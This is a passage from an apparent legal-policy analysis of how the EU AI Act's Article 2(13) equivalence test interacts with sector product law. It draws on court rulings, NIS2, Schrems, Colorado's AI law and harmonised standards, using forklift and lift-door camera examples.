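The Fifth Circuit's fire example fits the forklift well. An extinguisher is useful only after someone has noticed the fire, and the forklift's brakes are useful only after the camera has detected the person. A rule on extinguishers did not displace a rule on alarms, so a rule on stopping distance should not displace a rule on detection.

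A manufacturer would argue instead that the hazard is a truck running someone over, which machinery law regulates, and that poor training data is only one cause of it. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the hazard-by-hazard test does not determine which is right. General AI law is particularly exposed to this argument because an unrepresentative dataset does not hurt anyone by itself. Any AI requirement on data, logging or testing can therefore be described as addressing one cause of a physical hazard that sector law already covers.

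Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the manufacturer's case would improve if the machinery regulator wrote a comprehensive code on collision avoidance. The code could displace the data rule without mentioning data, because displacement depends on what the regulator meant to cover. Under *Wind Tre*, even a detailed code would not displace the rule unless it made the general duty impossible to meet. A code would do that if, for example, it required manufacturers to train their cameras only on one official set of images while the general law called for extra images of people in cold stores.

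Of these tests, strict conflict preserves the most protection and gives the least relief to manufacturers that complain of duplicated work. The Fifth Circuit sympathized with that complaint but held that avoiding duplication was only a secondary purpose of the law. It suggested that the sector regulator say clearly in each new rule which general rules it means to replace.

### What these judgments leave undecided

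In most of these cases, the courts decided which law applied without asking whether people would be safe enough afterwards. The Supreme Court did not examine whether the Coast Guard's rules for inspected vessels protect seamen as well as OSHA's would. The Fifth Circuit was willing to let a regulator displace a general rule without replacing it. *Wind Tre* kept the general law in force without comparing how well the two laws protect consumers. *Thames Water* is the exception, because it allowed the specific law to displace the general one only if it gave equal protection.

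The judgments also matter less where the legislature has decided which law applies. Section B displaces the AI Act's requirements whether or not the two laws conflict, so an inspector could not enforce Article 10 against a forklift manufacturer by citing *Wind Tre* and arguing that the two laws are compatible.

Section 4(b)(1) is more protective in one respect, because OSHA's rules stay in force until the other agency acts. When the railways relied on a proposed ventilation rule that matched an existing OSHA rule, the Fifth Circuit called the result they wanted "ludicrous", because a proposal with no legal force would have stopped OSHA from enforcing a rule already in effect. Moving machinery to Section B allows a similar result, because the Commission has not yet adopted the replacement rules.

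### Challenging an equivalence decision

Courts have a larger role where the legislators have left the decision to the Commission, as they did for Section A products in Article 2(13). Suppose the Commission finds that lift law protects passengers as well as Article 15 does, and adopts a delegated act that limits Article 15 for door cameras. If Parliament or the Council objected after the act took effect, they could not undo it by revoking the Commission's power, because revocation leaves existing acts in force. They would have to go to court, pass new legislation or persuade the Commission to change the act.

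Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows any member state, Parliament or the Council to seek annulment of an EU act without showing that it affects them, normally within about two months of publication. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, which opposed a broad equivalence clause during the negotiations, could therefore sue on principle.

Private parties face a harder test, although the Lisbon Treaty relaxed it in 2009. According to a Court of Justice of the European Union report on its work, they can now challenge a regulatory act without proving that it singles them out, if it directly affects them and needs no implementing measures. A delegated act is a regulatory act, but claimants must show that it affects their legal position. A limit on Article 15 changes what lift manufacturers must do, so passengers and consumer groups would probably fail this test, even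 though they would have the most reason to complain.

They could still attack the act indirectly. If a lift door crushed a passenger's hand and the manufacturer relied on the limit in its defence, the passenger could argue that the limit was invalid. A national judge who agreed could not set aside an EU act and would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The challenge might come years after the Commission's decision, and only after someone had been hurt.

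The challenger would mainly argue that the act fails one of the two conditions in Article 2(13). The challenger would also rely on Article 290 of the Treaty, which allows the Commission to supplement or amend only non-essential parts of a law. Parliament and the Council classed these limits as non-essential in recital 45 of the 2026 regulation. That would make the second argument difficult, but it might succeed against an act that removed, say, the whole of Article 10 for a class of products.

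EU judges usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions. They look for obvious errors and check that the Commission examined the relevant evidence and gave reasons, so a finding that two tests of a door camera are equally strict would be hard to overturn. They have been stricter where fundamental rights were at stake, as in the Schrems judgments on transfers of personal data to the United States. A limit that weakened the checks for bias against wheelchair users would therefore be easier to challenge.

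If the challenge succeeded, the annulled limit would disappear and Article 15 would apply to the lift camera in full. For machinery, annulment could make things worse. If a member state persuaded the court that the Commission's delegated acts for machinery were too weak, annulment would remove those requirements and leave the forklift with none specific to AI until the Commission wrote new ones. It would not bring back the AI Act, because the legislators themselves moved machinery to Section B. The court could avoid this gap by keeping the defective act in force in the meantime, as Article 264 of the Treaty allows.

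A member state could also sue if the Commission adopted nothing. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides. The court ruled the delay unlawful but could not write the missing rules itself, and the Commission did not adopt them until September 2017.

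## How have lawmakers and courts judged whether protection is equivalent?

The Commission has until August 2027 to judge which product laws protect people as well as the AI Act does, but the legislators gave it no method. Lawmakers have written tests for equivalent protection in cybersecurity, consumer products and exports of personal data. These tests differ in what they compare, how close the match must be, who decides, and when the decision must be reviewed.

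### Cybersecurity at banks

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) requires organisations such as energy suppliers, hospitals and banks to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. Under Article 4, a sector law replaces these duties if its own requirements are "at least equivalent in effect". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the application of Article 4 (1) and (2)* (2023) explain how to judge equivalence.

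The Commission treats risk management and reporting separately. On risk management, the sector law has to match the directive or go beyond it, and the Commission singles out four points:

1. The sector rules should cover everything the organisation does, not only its critical services or particular IT equipment.
2. They should protect the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data and services, across hardware, firmware and software.
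3. They should deal with every kind of hazard, so fire, flood, theft and power cuts count as well as hacking.
4. They should include the ten kinds of measure that the directive lists, such as incident handling, encryption and the security of suppliers.

For reporting, the comparison covers what kind of incident must be reported, to whom, with what content and by when. The directive requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. The sector law must also give the directive's authorities immediate access to the reports.

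Although the directive refers to equivalence "in effect", the guidelines compare one set of requirements with another. Nobody has to show that organisations under the sector law suffer fewer attacks or recover faster. A finding of equivalence doesn't need approval either, because Article 4 applies automatically. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and a law missing from the Commission's list may still qualify as equivalent. The Commission must review the guidelines regularly, but no particular event obliges it to start a review.

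The list contains one law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which governs IT risk in the financial sector. The Commission relied on Article 1(2) of DORA, where the legislators had already declared DORA a sector law for this purpose, rather than assessing it against the four points. The legislators adopted DORA and the directive on the same day in December 2022, so they presumably compared the two while drafting. However, DORA requires reports of "major" incidents and the directive requires reports of "significant" ones, and the Commission did not examine in its guidelines whether the two thresholds match.

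DORA displaced more of the directive than the duties that the Commission compares when judging equivalence. Financial supervisors took over enforcement. The directive's rules requiring company directors to approve security measures and attend training also stopped applying, on the ground that they are closely tied to the risk-management duties. DORA has its own rules on directors, but the guidelines did not make displacement depend on them. The Commission still kept banks covered by national cybersecurity strategies, emergency response teams and crisis plans, which work only if they cover every sector.

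### Products with several safety laws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has the provision closest to Article 2(13). It excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products outright. For other products, its Article 2(5) lets the Commission limit the act's application or exclude them from it where EU sector rules address the same risks. Any limit or exclusion must fit the overall framework for those products, and the sector rules must achieve the same or a higher level of protection.

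Article 2(13) of the AI Act has the same two-part structure but is narrower. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission compares levels of protection for a class of products and may exempt them from the whole act, whereas under the AI Act it compares one requirement at a time and can never exempt a product entirely. The comparison is also harder under the AI Act, because Article 2(13) mentions health, safety and fundamental rights instead of the single concern of cybersecurity, and a sector law may protect one of these well but not address another.

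Two older product safety tests depend on whether a more specific law covers a risk, not on how much protection that law gives. The General Product Safety Regulation, like the directive in the *Lidl* case, applies only to risks that more specific rules leave out, and Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation makes that regulation give way to more specific EU law in the same way. For example, if machinery law covers injuries from a robot lawnmower's blades, the general requirement no longer applies to the blades, even if it would have been stricter. If no sector rule covers how the mower learns its route, the general law still applies, and it lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors to consider when assessing safety.

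The manufacturer decides which of the two laws covers each risk, without an advance ruling, and an inspector or a court may later disagree. This arrangement is uncertain, but it adjusts automatically when the sector law changes. If legislators delete a blade rule from the sector law, the general law covers the blades again at once. A limit under Article 2(13), by contrast, would stay in place until the Commission changed it.

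### Personal data sent to the United States

EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to a country without an "adequate level of protection". The European Commission may find that a country meets this standard, and in 2000 it did so for American companies that certified their own compliance with the Safe Harbour principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected. An Irish court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

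In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, though not identical. A country may use different means, but these must "prove, in practice, effective". The Commission therefore has to examine both the country's rules and the practice meant to secure compliance with them. The Court accepted self-certification in principle, provided that someone can detect and punish companies that break the rules. The Commission's own reports had found that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply.

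The Court struck down the finding without examining the Safe Harbour principles themselves. The judges held that the Commission had to find, with reasons, that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection, but it had never stated this. They also required the Commission to check its findings periodically, and whenever evidence raises a doubt, because a country's protection can change. They reviewed the finding strictly because the right to data protection is important and a large number of people were affected.

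The Court of Justice of the European Union invalidated the Commission's replacement, the Privacy Shield, in July 2020. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the judges objected to surveillance programmes that went beyond what was strictly necessary and gave people outside the United States no guarantees. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), the same judgment upheld the standard contracts companies can use to protect exported data.

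In *Case C-311/18* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the contracts even though they cannot bind a foreign government. It explained that the exporter must check the law of the destination country and stop sending data if the recipient cannot honour the contract. If the exporter continues, the data protection authority must intervene. By contrast, a finding that a country's protection is adequate binds those authorities until the Court strikes it down, although they must still investigate complaints and can take their doubts to a court.

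### Colorado's untested exemption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. It exempted two kinds of system already under federal control. A system approved by an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Aviation Administration was exempt without any comparison of federal and state requirements. A system that only complied with a federal agency's standards was exempt if those standards were "substantially equivalent" to the state's requirements or stricter.

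FDA approval is weak evidence of equivalent protection because the agency mainly examines whether a device is safe and effective. A diagnostic program could pass that review without anyone checking how it affects patients' access to care. The legislators were more careful with banks, which qualified for the exemption only if a regulator examined them under rules that were substantially equivalent and required, at a minimum, regular audits for discrimination and steps to reduce it. In every case, the company claiming the exemption had to prove that it qualified.

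Nobody ever applied the test, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law removes the general duty to take care against discrimination. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it.

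Colorado's legislators mostly replaced the comparison of protections with fixed exemptions. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the rules on notices, records and consumer rights do not apply to a medical device under FDA oversight, regardless of what the FDA has checked. The bill keeps a comparison for lenders. When a lender refuses credit, the notice it sends under federal law also counts under state law, but only if it contains what state law requires. This is easy to verify, because anyone can check the notice against the state's requirements.

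### The choices behind each test

| Test | Unit of comparison | Words or results | Does enforcement count? | Who has to show equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 4 | Risk management and reporting, each point by point | Words | Not in the guidelines' comparison, apart from access to reports | Nobody in particular; the legislators settled it for DORA |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 2(5) | Overall protection for a class of products | Not specified | Not specified | The Commission |
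| General Product Safety Regulation and Machinery Regulation | Each risk | Words: does a rule cover the risk? | No | The manufacturer, at first |
| *Schrems* | Overall protection of rights | Both | Yes | The Commission, with reasons |
| Colorado, 2024 | The state act's requirements as a whole | Words | For banks, yes | The company |

A clause-by-clause comparison preserves each general AI safeguard until the sector law has a counterpart. But it can penalise a sector law that removes the hazard in another way. For example, if lift law required every door to reopen at a touch too light to hurt anyone, passengers might be as safe as with a well-trained camera, even though the law had no rules on training data. An overall comparison takes the door's protection into account, but it also lets a regulator offset worse protection for one group, such as wheelchair users, against better protection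 for everyone else.

Regulators can easily compare the wording of two laws before any product is on sale. For machine-learning systems, though, this may reveal little, because two laws can both require "appropriate" accuracy and lead to cameras with very different detection rates. Comparing results would expose the difference, but the AI Act's timetable makes that nearly impossible. The Commission must decide a year before the high-risk rules for products start, so it will have no accident record under the Act. It could still commission staged tests, or compare the technical standards under each law once they exist.

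A court that requires protection to work in practice may still judge it from documents. In 2015 the Court relied on the Commission's reports and on gaps in the Commission's reasoning, and did not measure how well Safe Harbour protected people. *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems* criticises EU data protection law for focusing on legal mechanisms at the expense of protection in practice.

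Enforcement matters less for lifts and toys than it did for Safe Harbour. For products in Section A, the authority that polices the sector law normally polices the AI Act too, so the same inspectors would remain in charge. But the penalties could change. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most provider duties, while most product laws leave penalties to each member state. If those penalties are lower, an identically worded rule may be a weaker deterrent.

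Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when there is no evidence. Evidence about how sector rules perform with machine-learning systems is scarce, so who bears the burden may decide more cases than the threshold for equivalence does. If companies had to prove equivalence, as in Colorado, large firms could pay for the studies but small ones could not. If the Commission had to prove it, as in *Schrems*, the public would pay and one finding would cover the whole industry.

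### Reading the two conditions of Article 2(13)

Condition (a) of Article 2(13) points to a clause-by-clause comparison, because the sector law must protect people at least as well as "the requirement or obligation concerned". Condition (b) adds a check on the overall level of protection under the AI Act. The Commission must satisfy both conditions, so a strong rule on testing cannot make up for a weak rule on logs. On this reading, a lift law with strict rules on doors but none on data would not justify limiting Article 10, even if it kept passengers safe.

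Condition (b) matters in its own right when requirements depend on each other. The Commission cannot limit Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale. But if it limited the logging rule in Article 12, manufacturers might have little data left for that monitoring. A limit that looks harmless on its own could therefore reduce the overall protection.

The better reading of condition (a) is that a sector law has an equivalent requirement only if it deals with the same cause of harm, such as unrepresentative data, in terms that an inspector could enforce. Every product law requires safe products in general terms, so if a general duty of safety were enough, nearly every AI Act requirement would have an equivalent and the condition would exclude almost nothing. A voluntary standard would not be enough by itself, because the article refers to requirements or obligations that the legislation "lays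 down".

The phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights" can be read in two ways. A manufacturer could argue that "or" means protecting any one of the three is enough. A lift rule on training data that prevents injuries would then displace Article 10 even if it ignored bias. On the other reading, the sector law must match the AI Act on each interest that the particular requirement protects. For Article 10, that includes protection against discrimination. If a requirement served only safety, the sector law would have to match it only on safety.

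Recital 5 of the 2026 regulation supports the second reading. It refers to the "relevant public interests" and requires the Commission to ensure that the AI Act's level of protection does not fall. Condition (b) supports the same reading, since dropping the check for bias would reduce that level. Limits on Article 10 or parts of Article 9 are therefore probably the hardest to justify, and limits on paperwork the easiest.

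It is less clear whether the Commission must look at how the rules work in practice. In 2015 the judges gave weight to the word "ensures" in the data protection directive. Article 2(13) refers to sector rules "providing" a level of protection, which a court could read in the same way. But it might equally decide that a lift regulation adopted by the EU's own legislators deserves more trust than a foreign surveillance regime.

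The text is clearer on the burden of proof. The Commission may limit a requirement only "where and to the extent that" the conditions hold, so if there is doubt, the AI Act requirement should stay in place. The article does not provide for reviews, but the Commission must specify the conditions under which each limit applies, and it could include events that would end the limit. For instance, a limit for door cameras could end if legislators weakened the lift rule, or if incident reports showed that the cameras missed more people than expected. Even without such a condition, a challenger could argue from *Schrems* that the Commission has to check periodically whether the limit is still justified.

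### The forklift's logs

Article 2(13) does not cover the forklift, but the Commission has to make a similar comparison when it writes the delegated acts for machinery. Logging shows how the comparison might go.

| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must record | Events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after sale and to let the deployer monitor it | For "self-evolving" systems, data on safety-related decisions; for all control systems, interventions and new versions of safety software |
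| Minimum storage | Six months | One year for decisions, five years for software versions |
| Purpose | Monitoring by the provider and deployer, and checks by authorities | Only to prove conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request |

Machinery law is stricter on how long records must be kept, but what the records must contain is harder to compare. The duty to record decisions covers the camera only if a model frozen before sale counts as "self-evolving". If it does not, the truck would log software updates and repairs but not what the camera detected, and the machinery rule would fall well short of Article 12.

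If the duty does apply, a staged test could show how useful each log is. Suppose testers drive the truck towards a dummy in a white hooded suit in the misty cold store 100 times, and the camera misses the dummy 12 times. An investigator then receives only the log. If it contains only detections and automatic braking, it shows none of the 12 misses, because nothing is recorded when the camera fails to detect the dummy. If it also contains the driver's own braking, the investigator can look for hard stops with no detection before them, and so find the misses in which the driver reacted in time. To find the others, the truck would also have to save some images.

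Article 12 supports the fuller log, since a system that cannot record its misses does little to identify risks. The machinery clause on decisions is more ambiguous, because a miss is arguably not a decision. The purposes also differ, because under machinery law the log is kept for answering an authority, so neither the manufacturer nor the warehouse operator has to look at it. Records showing a pattern of near misses in the cold store could go unread for a year and then be deleted.

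The machinery rule is stronger than the AI Act on storing records but weaker on what they must contain and how they are used. For a Section A product with the same rule, the Commission could limit the six-month storage duty in Article 19 and leave Article 12 unchanged. For the forklift, it would have to add the missing requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that cover frozen models, name the events to record and require the manufacturer to review them.

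Fundamental rights complicate the result because the log also shows when each driver braked and where colleagues walked. Storing it longer helps investigators but exposes workers to more surveillance. The machinery clause protects workers by reserving the data for the authorities. If the Commission gave the warehouse operator access to the log, as the AI Act would, it would improve safety but weaken that protection. It could preserve some of the protection by giving the operator the time and place of each near miss without the driver's name.

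## What does a presumption of conformity prove?

In EU product law, harmonised standards contain much of the detail that the Commission would need to compare two laws fairly. A lift manufacturer that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, so it doesn't have to argue from scratch that its door camera is accurate enough. But the presumption is a rule about who must prove what, and a camera that meets the standard may still miss people.

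### From request to Official Journal

The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, deals with quality management and took more than three years to produce. In 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write AI standards. They accepted and gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose members are experts sent by the national bodies. In October 2025 the committee's draft of EN 18286 went to enquiry, the stage at which the national bodies comment and vote. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026.

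A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials first check whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. The Commission cited EN 18286 in an implementing decision, and manufacturers have been able to rely on it since 14 October 2026.

Three years is not unusually slow. The European Commission (2026) noted in a decision on gymnastic equipment that it had sent CEN its request in September 2012. CEN's new standard for horses and bucks dates from 2023 and the one for asymmetric bars from 2024, and the decision followed in April 2026.

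The manufacturer buys the standard, usually from its national standards body, designs and tests the product to meet it, and lists it in the declaration of conformity. It may follow only some of the clauses, but then it needs other evidence that the product meets the requirements covered by the rest. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. That is probably truest for small firms, which cannot easily pay lawyers and laboratories to show compliance without them.

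### The annex that maps clauses to the law

An annex, usually called Annex ZA, lists the legal requirements to which a standard's presumption applies. Each row names one requirement and the clauses that cover it. These rows come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft. The drafters changed the table before publication, so they illustrate the method but are not a guide to the current standard.

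| Requirement in the AI Act | Clause in the draft | Remark in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(d), procedures for testing | 8.4 | None |
| Article 17(1)(g), risk management | 8.1 | Only with a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2), proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered | None |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | 9.4 | None |

A provider that followed clause 9.4 could rely on the presumption for Article 72, but it would have no presumption for Article 17(2), however carefully it had applied the rest of the standard. The remark on risk management makes one presumption depend on another article, for which no harmonised standard yet exists. The table also omits Articles 10 and 15, so a company could comply fully with this draft and still have no presumption of conformity for its training data or its camera's accuracy.

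The Commission could use the same format to compare a sector law with the AI Act under Article 2(13). It would put binding sector rules in the second column instead of the clauses of a voluntary standard. Here is how the table might look for the lift camera, with invented lift rules:

| AI Act requirement | Lift rule | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risks to health and safety | The manufacturer must list the ways the doors can injure someone, including camera errors, and reduce each risk | Yes |
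| Article 9, risks to fundamental rights | None | No |
| Article 10, bias in the data | None | No |
| Article 12, logs | The lift must record each time the doors reopen | Partly: it records nothing when the camera misses someone |
| Article 15, accuracy | The camera must detect a test dummy in 995 of 1,000 trials | Yes, for dummies |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | None | No |

The result depends heavily on how finely the Commission divides the articles. With a single row for Article 9, the lift rule on injuries might look like a match for the whole article, and the duty to consider passengers' rights could disappear along with the duty that the lift rule duplicates. With two rows, the Commission could limit only the half that lift law covers. Article 2(13) allows such partial limits.

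Annex ZA's format has one serious weakness as a model for comparing laws, because it records that a matching clause exists but leaves its strictness to the officials who review the standard before citing it. A comparison of laws would need another column stating whether the sector rule is at least as strict, with an explanation for each entry. In the accuracy row, someone would have to decide whether 995 dummies out of 1,000 is an "appropriate" level under Article 15, and whether a dummy is a fair substitute for a child with a scooter.

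### Rebuttal, objection and withdrawal

An inspector can rebut the presumption by showing that a product fails the legal requirement itself. If tests showed that the lift camera overlooked people in dark clothes, the manufacturer could not defend it merely by listing the standards it had followed. The manufacturer would still benefit from the presumption, because the authority would have to produce the evidence.

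According to Annex ZA of the draft, the presumption also lasts only while the Official Journal lists the standard, and other EU laws may apply to the same product. Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission may then withdraw or restrict the listing.

Germany used this procedure to object to EN 474-1, a standard for earth-moving machines such as excavators and loaders. It argued that the clause on the operator's field of view did not satisfy machinery law, which requires that the driver be able to see that nobody is in danger. The Commission agreed, and in January 2015 it published the reference to the latest version with a restriction, so that following the visibility clause no longer gave a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer could have followed that clause exactly and still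 have sold a machine that was unsafe under the law because the driver could not see enough of the people nearby.

The fault was in the standard, so every manufacturer that followed the clause could repeat it. The same could happen with learned systems. If a harmonised test for door cameras included no images of wheelchair users, every brand could pass it and still fail to detect them, and inspectors would have no better product on the market for comparison.

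### The legal status of standards

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, although private associations write them and compliance is voluntary. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the builder spent more than €1.5 million on repairs. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard based on a European one, and the builder sued.

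The judges held that a harmonised standard belongs to EU law once the Commission has published its reference, so they can interpret it. They also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided, under the law on the sale of goods, whether the stone was fit for its purpose. The presumption helps a manufacturer get its product onto the market, but it does not settle whether the buyer received what it paid for. A building owner could therefore sue over a door camera that kept missing people, even if the camera met every relevant standard.

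The Court drew a further consequence in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P) in March 2024. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards bodies hold copyright in the standards and earn money by selling them. The EU's lower court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged in a later decision on standards that the judges had found an overriding public interest in disclosure. People need to be able to read the standards that a product must meet to benefit from the presumption.

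This matters for any finding of equivalence that relies on standards. A disability organisation that suspected lift law of ignoring wheelchair users could request the lift standard and the AI standard and compare them clause by clause. However, the ruling concerned access to finished standards, and much of the argument about AI standards is over how they are developed. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, was about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the matter with the Commission in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

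### One standard out of a planned set

CEN and CENELEC presented their first AI Act standard with some excitement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything", though the same article calls it one of the first building blocks. The second description is more accurate. The standards still in preparation in October included those on:

- risk management, for Article 9
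- the quality of datasets and the management of bias, for Article 10
- logging, transparency and human oversight, for Articles 12 to 14
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, for Article 15

EN 18286 does almost nothing to help a Section A manufacturer qualify to check its own product, because Article 43(3) refers to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the standard mainly covers Article 17. In the enquiry draft, the only overlap was the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation.

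The standards bodies have tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target and asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The bodies also cut the number of stages before publication. According to CMS, a law firm, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their warning matters for the presumption of conformity because wide consultation is a large part of the reason to trust a privately written standard as an interpretation of the law.

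A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it. For EN 18286, that took about three months from adoption. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of December 2026 would give a presumption from around April 2027. That would be well before the high-risk rules for products start in August 2028, but only four months before the Commission's deadline for deciding where sector law offers equivalent protection.

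### Do the standards test the camera or the paperwork?

Critics object that the AI standards prescribe processes but set few performance thresholds, so meeting them reveals little about how a learned system behaves. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 partly supports this objection. Clause 8.4 requires the provider to draw up test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but lets the provider set the limits.

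Suppose two companies make door cameras. One requires its camera to detect 999 of every 1,000 people in the doorway, and the other requires only 900. Both write down their limits, run reproducible tests and keep the results. An auditor who looked only at clause 8.4 could pass both, although the second company's camera is allowed to miss a hundred times as many people.

The second company would have more trouble with the rest of the draft. It must derive accuracy requirements from the camera's intended purpose, the law and its own risk assessment, and its tests must follow best practice. If an investigation of a serious accident found the quality system inadequate, the company would have to review that system. An assessor therefore has grounds to ask why one miss in ten is acceptable and can look for the answer in the company's file, but has no number to compare that rate with.

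The objection also does less damage to EN 18286 because Article 17 itself asks for procedures. A standard on quality management could hardly do anything else, and it gives no presumption about accuracy. The standards for Article 15 will be a better test. The draft says a planned standard on computer vision will offer methods for evaluating such systems, which suggests a common way of measuring cameras without a minimum score. If so, the objection will mostly hold there too. A common method would still be useful, because inspectors could compare the 999 camera with the 900 camera on the same scale.

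A threshold can look demanding and still prove very little about the passengers a camera is most likely to miss, unless the standard also fixes how many of them the test must include. To show with 95% confidence that a camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is roughly 0.05. If 30 of those trials involved wheelchair users, passing the test would rule out only a miss rate above roughly 1 in 10 for them.

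Older performance tests do not transfer easily to learned systems either. ISO 3691-4, an international standard for driverless trucks, uses cylinders to represent parts of a person. One, 200 millimetres across and 600 long, lies in the truck's path. This works well for a laser scanner, which reacts to any solid object that is large enough. A camera system trained to recognise people might fail to detect the cylinder but still stop for a pedestrian. Alternatively, its developers might train it on cylinders and never notice that it misses someone in a white suit.

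### The standard-setters' reply

Supporters of the standards answer that processes can be checked. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says EN 18286 turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Such checks do catch some dangerous products, such as a camera whose maker never tested it in the dark.

They can also point to gaps in the science. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributed the delays partly to the regulator wanting standards in areas with no existing state of the art. A committee that invented a threshold under those conditions might lock in a bad number for years. The AI Act's standards must also suit every sector, and no single detection rate could make sense for lift doors, X-ray images and software that ranks job applicants.

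This is a good defence of leaving numbers out of a general standard, but it doesn't explain why a manufacturer should get a presumption on accuracy without any number. The number would most obviously go in a standard for a particular product, written by people who know both the product and the technology. A committee on lifts could specify the people, lighting and clothing for trials of a door camera, and the rate the camera must reach.

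The 2026 amendments may lead to standards of that kind. Article 40(2) now requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. According to recital 21 of the amending regulation, these should reduce repeated tests, documents and reports, especially for small firms. A lift manufacturer could then follow one standard and be presumed to comply with both the AI Act and the law on lifts.

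The amendment's wording doesn't guarantee useful joint standards. The Commission must request "standardisation deliverables", which include harmonised standards only where appropriate. They can also be technical reports, such as CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a planned guide that will give no presumption of conformity. The amended article sets no delivery date. Under Recital 21, the joint texts should build on harmonised standards already listed in the Official Journal under each law, but only one is listed so far under the AI Act. A joint standard on the accuracy of door cameras therefore presumably has to wait for the general standard on accuracy. The amendment also doesn't require the joint texts to contain thresholds, so a committee could simply merge two sets of paperwork.

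### Common specifications as the fallback

If the standards bodies fail to deliver harmonised standards, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, by implementing act. A system that meets them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a harmonised standard. Machinery manufacturers may also use either kind for now.

The Commission may use this power only if it has already requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or produced a standard that does too little for fundamental rights. There must also be no relevant standard listed in the Official Journal or likely to be listed there within a reasonable time. The missed deadlines of 2025 seem to satisfy the first condition, but the standards bodies have promised to deliver by the end of 2026,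 which makes the second harder to meet.

Common specifications put more pressure on manufacturers than harmonised standards do. A company that ignores a harmonised standard loses the presumption, but one that ignores a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Common specifications are also more open in some respects. The Commission publishes them free of charge, a committee of national officials votes on them, and a member state can challenge them directly in court. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the specification.

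Sector laws have similar fallbacks, and EU legislators have been revising them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the institutions' positions, as of March, on changes to seven regulations, including the machinery regulation. If both the AI Act and a product law allow common specifications, the Commission could in principle write a matching pair and set a detection rate for door cameras in each. It would need engineers who know what rate is achievable, and JTC 21 has already recruited many of the people in Europe who might know.

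## Who checks a learned system inside a product, and are they qualified?

The shortage of engineers that slows work on the AI standards also affects the people who check products. Who does the checking depends on the sector. A public authority approves airliners. Lifts must always be checked by a notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. Most toy manufacturers check their own products. Market surveillance authorities can inspect lifts and toys, but usually only once they are on sale.

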